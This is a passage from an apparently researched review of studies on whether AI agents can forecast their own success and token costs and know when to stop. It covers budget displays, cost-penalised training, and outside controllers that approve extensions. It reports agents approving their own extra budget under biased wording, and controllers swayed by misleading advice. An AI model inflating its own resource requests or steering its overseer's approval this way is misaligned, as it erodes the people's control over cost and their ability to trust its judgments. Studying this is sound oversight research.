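| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 29% | 42% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 45% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 51% | 71% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 7% | 85% | 14.8% |

The warehouse simulation accounts for 97% of the false alarms. It has no natural point of success or failure, so the researchers chose cash targets and limits that made half the cases impossible. Results from such a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

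The bug-fixing results look better for self-regulation, because no model raised a false alarm there. However, the researchers checked only a sample of 512 points per model, and an agent that assessed itself after every round would have more chances to give up wrongly. The alarms would also have stopped only 44 of the 125 failed runs.

The value of such an alarm depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks at $1 each and 40 of them fail. If an alarm halves the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes, it saves $20, or about $6.67 for each success lost. The company should switch it off if a success is worth more than that.

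The alarm also isn't a complete stopping rule, because it indicates whether the agent can finish within a limit someone else has chosen, but not whether finishing is worth the tokens.

### Training better forecasts

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast in a simple version of Sokoban. Before training, its judgments of whether a run could still succeed were correct only 25.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. After training on 794 examples with the right answers, it was correct about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the ability and mainly needed to learn how to express it.

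The model's predicted ranges improved more slowly. Before training, 10.5% contained the true figure. Training on the examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers found by trial and error, raised this to 47%, with the middle of the range typically 28% away from the truth. Teaching the model to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side raised the share to about 90%, but ranges that wide are not very informative when the whole puzzle has a limit of 2,500 tokens. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely because the model ended up answering "impossible" every time.

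The models mostly learned skills specific to the task. Models trained on Sokoban or the search questions kept only 17% to 36% of their score when Lin and colleagues tested them on the other task. Training on SWE-bench bugs barely worked. The small model's yes-or-no forecasts were right 29% of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true figure. Other training methods may do better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a large gain in calibration from training an agent's confidence on the final outcomes of its runs.

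### Evidence from newer models

These measurements are quickly becoming outdated. The newest model in the four main studies, Claude Opus 4.7, was available by April 2026, and the oldest models date from 2024. Many of the tests also switched off or restricted the models' reasoning before a forecast. Bai and colleagues found that token forecasts improved steadily from one Claude Sonnet model to the next, so later models may well forecast better. But the mixed trends in confidence are a reason not to assume this.

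Later studies suggest that forecasting is still difficult. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Qwen3.5 models four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. In 42% of the configurations tested, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, although the set-up was identical, so no single forecast could have been right about all of those runs. Telling the agent more about the task improved its calibration and reduced its costs. Asking it to check its work had little effect on how it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially.

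*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the token forecasts with six models, including GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026). Ranges forecast at the start of a task should have contained the actual token use 90% of the time, but did so only 53% of the time.

They also compared the agents' forecasts with those of a small statistical program trained on records of past runs. On SWE-bench bugs, GPT-5.4's forecasts at the start of a run were off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the program's by 144,000. Across all the models and tasks, the program was no better at this stage than the best alternative. It was more accurate during the run, when its average error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 80,000, compared with 126,000 for GPT-5.4. The program took about 33 milliseconds per run and never called a language model.

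This weakens the argument that agents should decide because they know more about the task. Information from the run does improve forecasts, but an outside monitoring program can also use it, and here the program forecast better than the agent did. The program needs records of similar runs, which a company with a new kind of task won't have. Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to test limits based on the program's forecasts. Runs under these limits used 21% fewer tokens than under a fixed budget that let the same share finish.

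## Experiments: teaching models to judge when more computation pays

Training that rewards a language model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to use fewer tokens. The poor forecasts in the last section may therefore be partly due to this kind of training. Several groups have changed the reward, or the information the model receives, to see whether it can learn to judge when more computation is worthwhile.

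### Charging for each token of reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. Before answering a question $x$, a model can write out a chain of reasoning $z$. If the right answer is $y$, the chain earns

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the price of a token. The first two terms measure how much the chain helps, and the last is its cost.

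Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 10% without reasoning. One chain of reasoning raises this to 80% in 150 tokens, and another raises it to 70% in 80 tokens. The benefits are the natural logs of these eightfold and sevenfold increases, 2.08 and 1.95. With the penalty of 0.1 per token that De Sabbata and colleagues used, the longer chain loses 7 more points for its 70 extra tokens, so the shorter chain scores much higher.

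The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes four chains for each question.
2. A program calculates their rewards and discards chains that score below the average for their question.
3. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the remaining chains.
4. The new model writes the chains for the next round.

De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on up to 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They then compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains of reasoning that lead to the right answer, regardless of length.

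| Model | Method | Accuracy score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3B | Reward with a token cost | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 8B | Examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B | Reward with a token cost | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, at similar or better accuracy. But a model can save tokens by reasoning less about everything, without judging which questions need it. To test for this, the researchers separated easy questions, which the original model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones, which it couldn't. With the new reward, the smaller model wrote half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with about two-thirds as many with STaR. The larger model wrote 36% fewer on easy questions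 with either method, so its extra savings came from shorter reasoning on easy and hard questions alike.

The trained model does not calculate the reward when it answers a new question, because that would require the right answer. It behaves as it was trained to, much as a bounded-optimal program follows choices its designer made in advance.

### Choosing when to plan

An agent has to judge at every step whether more computation is worthwhile. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. They first made a 70-billion-parameter model plan at fixed intervals, without additional training, and found that it did best at intermediate frequencies. In the network search, the agent that planned before every move retraced its steps most often, apparently because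 it kept changing its plan.

When told to "plan only when necessary", models often planned every time or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to plan. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals. They then trained it on Crafter with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress in the game and penalizing tokens used on plans.

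Both stages of training mattered. With reinforcement learning alone, a model that could plan did worse than one that couldn't. With both stages, the planning model did better than a model that had imitated the same games with the plans removed. It also scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 against 0.379, while writing 85% fewer tokens. That last comparison makes the training look more effective than it was, because only the smaller model had practised the game. Outperforming an agent that never plans also does not show that choosing when to plan works better than a good fixed schedule.

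Higher penalties made the model plan less without greatly harming its play. A penalty on tokens can therefore change an agent's behaviour if its training includes the penalty. But the agent chose when to think and never had to decide whether the game was worth continuing.

### Skipping a problem to save tokens for the next

Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to decide whether to attempt a problem or skip it. The model receives three mathematics problems and must work through them in order within a shared limit of 1,024 tokens. Software cuts it off at the limit, so the model has discretion only within that cap. Before each problem, it forecasts which of several ranges its token use will fall into, and it can skip the problem.

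The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned from its own correct solutions, with each forecast corrected to match the number of tokens it had used. It was also trained to skip problems it repeatedly failed to solve. Reinforcement learning then gave it a point for a problem only when both its answer and its forecast range were correct. A model can earn that point partly by adjusting its solution to fit the forecast, so the forecast also works as a limit it sets for itself.

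Zhao and colleagues tested the model on sets of problems that usually put the hardest first, using both the original limit and one half as large. These are the average numbers of problems solved, out of three:

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| After learning from examples | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a program choosing the order | 0.96 | 0.83 |
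| After reinforcement learning as well | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o-mini was better at the larger limit but coped badly when the limit was halved. Changing the order of the problems shows how much of the small model's improvement came from rationing tokens. With easier problems first and 512 tokens, the untrained model's score rose from 0.15 to 0.56, because it no longer used up the limit on a problem it couldn't solve. The fully trained model's score rose only from 0.93 to 1.08, so it had learned to save tokens for later problems. But it still solved nearly twice as many problems as the untrained model when the easier ones came first, so training must also have made its solutions shorter or its mathematics better.

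The program in the third row attempted problems in order of how much computation the model predicted they would need, starting with the least. This worked about as well as letting the same model decide. Once a model can forecast how much computation it will need, simple outside software may be able to do much of the rationing.

### Supplying the estimate and leaving the choice to the agent

An agent may stop at the wrong time because its estimates are wrong or because it uses good estimates badly. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separated these causes by first estimating the agent's uncertainty, then putting that estimate in the prompt and letting the agent choose what to do.

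Their simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, but each check shrinks the prize. In one game, the chances for boxes A, B and C were 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check left only a fifth of the prize. Guessing B at once is worth 0.68 on average. If the agent checks B first, it finds the prize 68% of the time. Otherwise it should guess C, which then has a 0.28/0.32 = 87.5% chance. Checking first is therefore worth

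$$0.2 \times (0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.875) = 0.192$$

so the agent should guess. If a check left 90% of the prize, checking first would be worth 0.87 and the agent should check. The switch comes when a check leaves about 71% of the prize.

Ding and colleagues ran 100 such games, with varying chances and discounts, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

| Agent | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
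|---|---|---|
| No chances given, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No chances given, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Chances given, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Chances given, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

With plain prompting and reasoning, the model earned 27% less than the best policy. Telling it the chances reduced the shortfall to 4%. The 23-point difference reflects missing information rather than bad reasoning, because an agent that doesn't know the chances can't tell which box to try. In the game above, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely and correctly worked out that it should guess at once, but it had no reason to guess B. Knowing the chances wasn't enough by itself. When the model knew them but could not reason before acting, it checked A, the least likely box, and then B, leaving only 4% of the prize.

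Real tasks require estimating the chances. For a set of trivia questions, the agent could answer from memory or search first, which reduced the reward by a varying amount. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using its record on other questions. This cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.62 to 0.03. Always searching raised accuracy from 23% to 58%, so an agent with a 30% chance of knowing the answer should search only if that leaves at least 52% of the reward. The agent earned 0.293 on average with the corrected estimates and 0.283 without them, a much smaller improvement than in the box game.

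A third task tested reinforcement learning. The agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code to see whether it worked. Each test or run reduced the reward, by an amount that varied from case to case. File names gave hints about the format, and a small separate program learned to turn these hints into probabilities.

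| Agent | Without the estimates | With the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning without the estimates always tested the format before running any code, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty than a test. A good policy would change with the penalties, as the agent with estimates did. Ding and colleagues compared these agents with fixed strategies, not with the best possible policy, so the results don't show how much reward this mistake lost. The estimates helped most when the penalty for running code was relatively small. When it was large, testing first was usually sensible anyway, and the estimates made no clear difference.

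This design depends on the quality of the estimates. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for every format, the reward was 0.251, slightly below what reinforcement learning achieved with no estimates. Confident but wrong estimates lowered it to 0.203.

### Training confidence on how the run ends

A model's confidence can also be trained directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, that states after every action how likely the whole run is to succeed. When the run ends, each statement earns

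$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If the true chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns only 0.35.

The first experiments trained the model on recorded runs in three small text environments, covering household tasks, text games and online shopping. The table gives the AUROC for separating steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones. The last column shows how well a simple formula did using only the step number and output length.

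| Environment | Before training | After training | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The formula does well because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. This doesn't much help an agent decide early whether to continue. After the researchers removed the influence of step number and length, the trained model's AUROCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned something beyond those two factors.

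In a separate experiment, the agent trained on its own live runs of the household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of the improvement came from learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence before training was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs.

The agent also got better at telling which tasks it would fail. Over the first three steps of a run, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But it showed no clear improvement at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. An agent can use the first ability to skip tasks it will fail, but it needs the second to decide whether to abandon an unlucky attempt and start again. After separate training on the text games, the agent improved at comparing attempts in the first few steps, but the improvement vanished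 over the full run. The agent did not use its confidence to decide when to stop in either environment.

### Frontier models choosing experiments

The models in these training experiments were small, and much larger ones can ration some kinds of computation very well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor.

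Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and at least two attempted each problem under the same limits. The best expert attempt on each problem was the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

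Part of this skill is predicting what an experiment will show, since an experiment with a predictable result is rarely worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier ones. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

However, every run continued until it reached a limit, and a model gained nothing by leaving computing time unused. Abandoning a bad idea could still free time for a better one, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this partway through an experiment. When it cancelled an experiment, the reason was usually a software fault. It also rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, whereas the strongest experts measured this at the start and later ignored improvements too small to be meaningful.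 Only 43% of its runs improved after the first 30 hours. In the rest, a perfect judge of when to stop could have saved at least a quarter of the computing time.

Requiring more thought may help models cancel bad experiments. In one test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking during an experiment until the experiment finished or it had written 200,000 tokens. It often began to list in advance which results would make it cancel the experiment. Its experiments became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the gain could be due to chance, and the total cost rose by 53%.

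### Why choosing well is different from giving up

An agent can choose the best experiment just by ranking the options correctly, but to know when to stop, it also has to judge whether the best remaining option is worth running.

Suppose three experiments have benefits of $30, $6 and $4, and each costs $10 to run. An agent that thinks each benefit is three times as large will still run them in the right order, but it will run all three, for a net gain of $10, when stopping after the first would have gained $20. A fixed budget for exactly one experiment would hide this mistake, because the agent would still choose the best one.

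This applies the earlier distinction between discrimination and calibration to the value of experiments. When to stop also depends on what else the computing time could achieve, and the agent may know nothing about the other work waiting for the same machine. Someone outside can account for that work by setting the minimum expected benefit per unit of computing time, as Hay and colleagues did when they tuned the stopping threshold for their Go program.

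### Do trained stopping rules carry over to new tasks?

None of these training experiments shows an agent's stopping rule working on a new kind of task. De Sabbata and colleagues came closest by testing their models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions they had not used in training. The models wrote 28% to 36% fewer tokens than with STaR, with smaller cuts in subjects such as physics and engineering that need several steps of reasoning. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% and the larger one's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, with overlapping margins of error. This is good evidence that a habit of shorter reasoning can carry over to new questions, but the models were answering one short question at a time.

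The other tests were closer to the training conditions. Zhao and colleagues changed the token limit but still tested on mathematics, and Paglieri and colleagues used the same game for reinforcement learning and their main tests. The agent that learned to predict its own failure needed new training for the text games. Lin and colleagues' trained forecasters, described earlier, lost most of their score when switched between puzzles and search questions.

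Calibrate-Then-Act avoids part of this problem because the reasoning about whether to compute more is the same in every task, and a model can do it without special training. But the estimates it relies on come from a different source in each task. The trivia questions needed a record of the model's past confidence, and the data files needed a program trained on file names. A coding agent facing an unfamiliar kind of bug would have no such record or program.

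Frontier models choose experiments well on unfamiliar problems. Jaffe and Sherburn tested them on problems written from scratch and kept private. A similar test of whether models know when to give up would have to reward them for the computing time they leave unused.

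## Experiments: showing agents a limit, enforcing it, or letting another model decide

Most people who run agents can't retrain the model, but they can tell it how much computation it has left. Two tests of this approach seem to contradict each other.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents hard questions to answer by searching the web and reading pages. Software enforced separate limits on searches and pages. Some agents also had a display, called the Budget Tracker, that showed their budget for each and updated after every step. With both limits at 100, the display raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6% on a set of 1,266 questions. Random variation could explain a gain of that size in one test, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage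 points.

The same model's results at other limits show what the display did to spending:

| Display | Limit | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

An agent with the display and a limit of 10 did about as well as one with a limit of 100 and no display, and cost 31% less. But at a limit of 10, agents with the display spent more than those without it, 6.8 cents compared with 5.2. Adding the display at that limit cost about 64 cents per additional right answer, while raising the limit from 10 to 100 cost about $2 per additional right answer.

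Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports that a similar display did not meaningfully change spending, success or the number of rounds. Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. A message in the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, and warned that the task would fail if the agent went over budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Telling the agent that its score would fall with every token used made no difference either. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

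### Why one display worked and the other didn't

The kind of task can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also tested their display on SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent, the same simple agent program Ramp used. With a limit of 50 commands, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of the bugs without the display and 55.4% with it. It used about 46 commands per bug either way.

Without the display, raising the limit from 50 commands to 60 increased success to 53.2%, so many agents must have been within a few commands of a finished fix when the software stopped them. The display probably helped by prompting agents to submit their work in time.

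In the web searches, the usual problem was stopping too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same number of searches with a limit of 30 as with a limit of 100, because it generally stopped after concluding that it had found the answer or was stuck. A display showing 85 unused searches gives such an agent a reason to continue. In a test on customer-service conversations with a limit of 10 tool calls, the display reduced the average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4 and raised success from 47.8% to 55.5%. With a limit of 50, the average number of calls rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8, and success rose from 59.0% to 63.2%.

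A display can therefore be useful without reducing spending, and measuring only spending may miss the benefit. This doesn't explain Ramp's result, though, because success didn't change there either.

The unit used for the limit is a more promising explanation. An agent with five commands left can tell that it has five more to run, but an agent with 5,000 tokens left can't tell whether the next file will use 500 of them or all 5,000. If the count also includes text that the agent rereads, each step uses more of the limit than the one before. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) offers some informal support for counting commands. The paper's version of mini-swe-agent includes a count of the commands used, because agents without one tended to use up their limit exploring the code and submit nothing. The paper gives no figures for the improvement.

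The displays also came with different instructions. Liu and colleagues told their search agents how to change their behavior as the budget shrank. With at least 70% left, the agents should try three to five different searches at once. Below 30%, they should make one focused search, and below 10%, search only if essential. Ramp's prompt described the consequences of overspending but included no such advice. Liu and colleagues never tested the count without the advice, so the advice may account for much of the effect.

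### A test with a placebo

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, controlled for this with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length saying that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. Their main test ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, on 136 short programs with one bug each. The model submitted a complete program every round, and the only feedback it received was the number of hidden tests passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

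| Added to the prompt | Cap enforced? | Bugs fixed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| The irrelevant sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the model about its cap raised success by 4.4 points compared with a prompt that added nothing, but a placebo, an irrelevant sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The 4.4-point gain therefore isn't good evidence that agents benefit from knowing their budget. The 2.8-point difference between the two sentences could be due to chance. A running countdown did no better than an irrelevant line repeated every round (58.0% against 58.7%), and asking the model to plan its work within the budget didn't help.

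Liu and colleagues did not include a placebo, so part of their gains may come from the extra text. An effect like the one Nabi and colleagues found would explain less than half of the 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench, but it could easily explain the gains of one or two points on web searches.

The agent in the placebo test also could do little with the information. It submitted a full program every round, so it couldn't run out of budget before submitting a finished fix, and with only two attempts it had almost nothing to ration. The result is good evidence against announcing tight token caps on short repair tasks, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has to divide 50 commands between exploring, editing and testing.

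Ramp suggests that language models ignore budgets because nobody has trained them to watch their own spending. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) partly supports this. Agents trained with a reward that depended on a budget learned to use a display of their total and remaining budget, whether it was measured in steps, tokens or calls to outside services. They also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. Agents with ordinary training for agent tasks complied only weakly with their budgets. But the Gemini and Claude models in the search tests did better with a display even without such special training, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

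The results most likely mean that a display helps an untrained agent when it counts something the agent can plan with, comes with concrete advice, and corrects a mistake the agent would otherwise make. None of these studies tested this directly by giving one model the same bugs with four displays, counting either tokens or commands, with and without the advice.

### What a cap costs, and what a bigger one buys

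The placebo experiment also measured the effect of enforcement. With nothing added to the prompt, the cap lowered success by 20 points and cut the tokens used per fixed bug from 13,720 to 1,179. Whether the savings justify the lost fixes depends on how much a fix is worth. The cap was also very tight. On another set of short programs, Nabi and colleagues compared caps worth one, two and four attempts, and the model fixed 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% of the bugs.

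A looser cap could have kept much of the saving. Of the 544 uncapped runs, 136 reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used most of the tokens. Stopping them at 10,000 would have saved more than two thirds of the total across all runs, without affecting any fix that took fewer than 10,000 tokens. A cap far above ordinary needs works best when, as here, a minority of runs use most of the tokens.

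However, raising a stated limit doesn't reliably make an agent choose better. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a price list for their tools and a budget in the same units. For 115 of the questions, an agent had to buy an expensive research tool, which brought the total to about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never bought the tool with a budget of 202 units. It did so once with 370 and three times with 644, although both budgets were large enough every time.

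For another 72 questions, a search that used little of the budget was enough. As the budget rose from 90 to 480, all three models tested spent more on these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average spending rose from 116 to 248 units, and the share of questions on which it needlessly bought the research tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4%. So agents sometimes treat a stated budget as an amount to use up, rather than ignoring it.

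### Making agents continue

If an agent stops too early, software can make it continue. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2025 called budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues adapted it to web searches. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the software prompted it to check other sources, noting that it still had budget, until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, while agents with the budget display kept improving for longer.

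The same researchers built a more elaborate system called BATS, which adds a plan and a check to the display. The plan is a branching list of steps, which the agent revises as it learns more and its budget shrinks. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each condition in the question and chooses one of three actions:

- accept the answer
- continue along the same line, if the line is promising and enough budget remains
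- abandon the line and start another, with a summary of what went wrong

Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts new attempts until a budget runs out. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

With limits of 100, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6%. Searches per question rose from 14 to about 87, and the cost per question rose from 10 cents to about $1.10, so each additional right answer cost roughly $8. Much of the improvement therefore came from more computation. But BATS also used that computation better than a simpler method that runs the ordinary agent repeatedly until the budget is gone and takes the most common answer. On a set of Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question. The simpler method needed more than 50 cents per question to do about as well.

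BATS also tests how well an agent can judge that it has finished. On the English questions, stopping at the first accepted answer gave an accuracy of 18.7%, almost 6 points lower than continuing with more attempts. The check still helped, since the version that stopped early scored 15.4% without it.

### Who approves an extension

Another option is to pause the agent when it reaches its limit and decide whether to raise the limit. Ramp first let the coding agent make that decision. The agent approved the increase 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented approval and refusal neutrally.

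The 18-point gap is worrying because the wording contained no information about the bug. The high approval rates are harder to interpret. Ramp doesn't report how many of those runs would have succeeded with more tokens, and if most would have, approving most of them was right. The agent's only task was also to fix the bug, and it had no reason to save money, so refusing meant failing. Delegation theory predicts that such an agent will ask for too much.

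Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. It received the task and a summary of the tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed so far, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own progress. Ramp chose 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed if they continued and half of which would fail. The controller earned 1 point for approving a run that would succeed, nothing for approving one that would fail, and half a point for refusing either, so it should approve whenever it estimated the chance of success at above 50%.

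The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

| Controller | Correct overall | Approved, of runs that would succeed | Refused, of runs that would fail | Approved, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 48% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 58% | 52% | 53% |
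| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 72% | 62% | 55% |

Someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 cases, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance.

Ramp's published figures show that all six controllers approved between 53% and 59% of the runs, which doesn't fit its statement that four of them approved "in almost every case". The discrepancy matters because a stricter threshold can correct excessive optimism but not a poor ability to tell which runs would succeed. The table suggests that most of these controllers had the second problem.

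When Ramp gave the controllers the true odds for each run, all six made the right decision every time. This only required them to compare a number with one half, but it shows that they could act on a good estimate and couldn't produce one from the summary. When told that about half of such runs succeed, they were still right only 52% to 62% of the time. Ding and colleagues' box game also suggested that the difficulty lies in producing the estimate.

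A line of advice from "a colleague" had a much larger effect. The controllers were right 64% to 100% of the time with good advice and 6% to 52% with bad advice. Opus 4.6 changed least, from 64% to 52%, while GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 98% to 6%. It therefore seems wise to keep the coding agent's opinion from the controller, since a confident but mistaken agent could talk most of these models into approving things they should reject.

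Ramp concludes that spending should be controlled from outside the agent, which is also what its products do. Its experiments support part of this by showing that one agent's approvals depended on how the question was worded. But Ramp didn't ask the coding agent to judge the same 100 runs, so the experiments don't show that the separate controllers judged better than the agent would have. Four of the six controllers did no better than chance. A controller with records of similar runs might do better, as the small statistical program in the TokenCast study did when it forecast token use.

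### Holding models to their own plans

An agent with a queue of tasks has to decide which to attempt and when to stop. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested whether models can plan this in advance. A model receives 30 problems and a token budget. Before solving any, it lists the problems it will attempt, in order, and how many tokens it allocates to each.

To score the plans, the researchers first had each model attempt every problem once and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. In the main test, the budget was half of the total for all 30 problems. The score, called the triage efficiency ratio, is

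$$\eta = \frac{V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

where $V_{\text{model}}$ is the number of problems that the model's plan solves within the budget. $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for problems taken in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the number for a perfect planner that knows which problems the model can solve and what each one takes. Suppose the perfect planner solves 12 problems and random selection solves 6. A plan that solves 9 scores 0.5, and a plan that solves 4 scores about −0.33.

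Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored every plan under two sets of rules. When allocations were advisory, each attempt ran until the model finished, and work stopped at the first problem that no longer fitted in the total budget. When allocations were binding, software cut off each attempt at its own allocation, and an unfinished attempt scored nothing. The full allocation also counted as used, even if the model finished early.

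The study covered 20 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 set-ups. Each set-up was tested on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and a mixture of expert questions, giving 120 results. Of these, 74 were better than random selection when the allocations were advisory, but only 12 were when the allocations were binding. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning was the only set-up that beat random selection in all four subjects.

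Binding allocations can ruin a plan. Suppose each of the 30 problems takes 4,000 tokens and the total budget is 60,000. A model that divides the budget evenly gives each problem 2,000 tokens and finishes none of them. If it instead gives 5,000 tokens to each of 12 problems, it can finish all 12. To plan well, the model must choose the right problems and also forecast how many tokens each will take, which agents tend to underestimate.

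The comparison puts the model's plan at a disadvantage, because random selection had no limits on individual problems. A negative score with binding allocations means that the plan did worse than taking problems at random and letting each one run to its end, not that the model chose worse problems than chance would. The ordinary prompt for solving a problem also didn't mention the allocation, so the model was working under a cap it had set earlier but couldn't see.

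In a further test, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models their own allocation for each problem but didn't enforce it:

| Model | Answers within its own limit | Accuracy, not told | Accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 16% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 8.4% | 13.3% |

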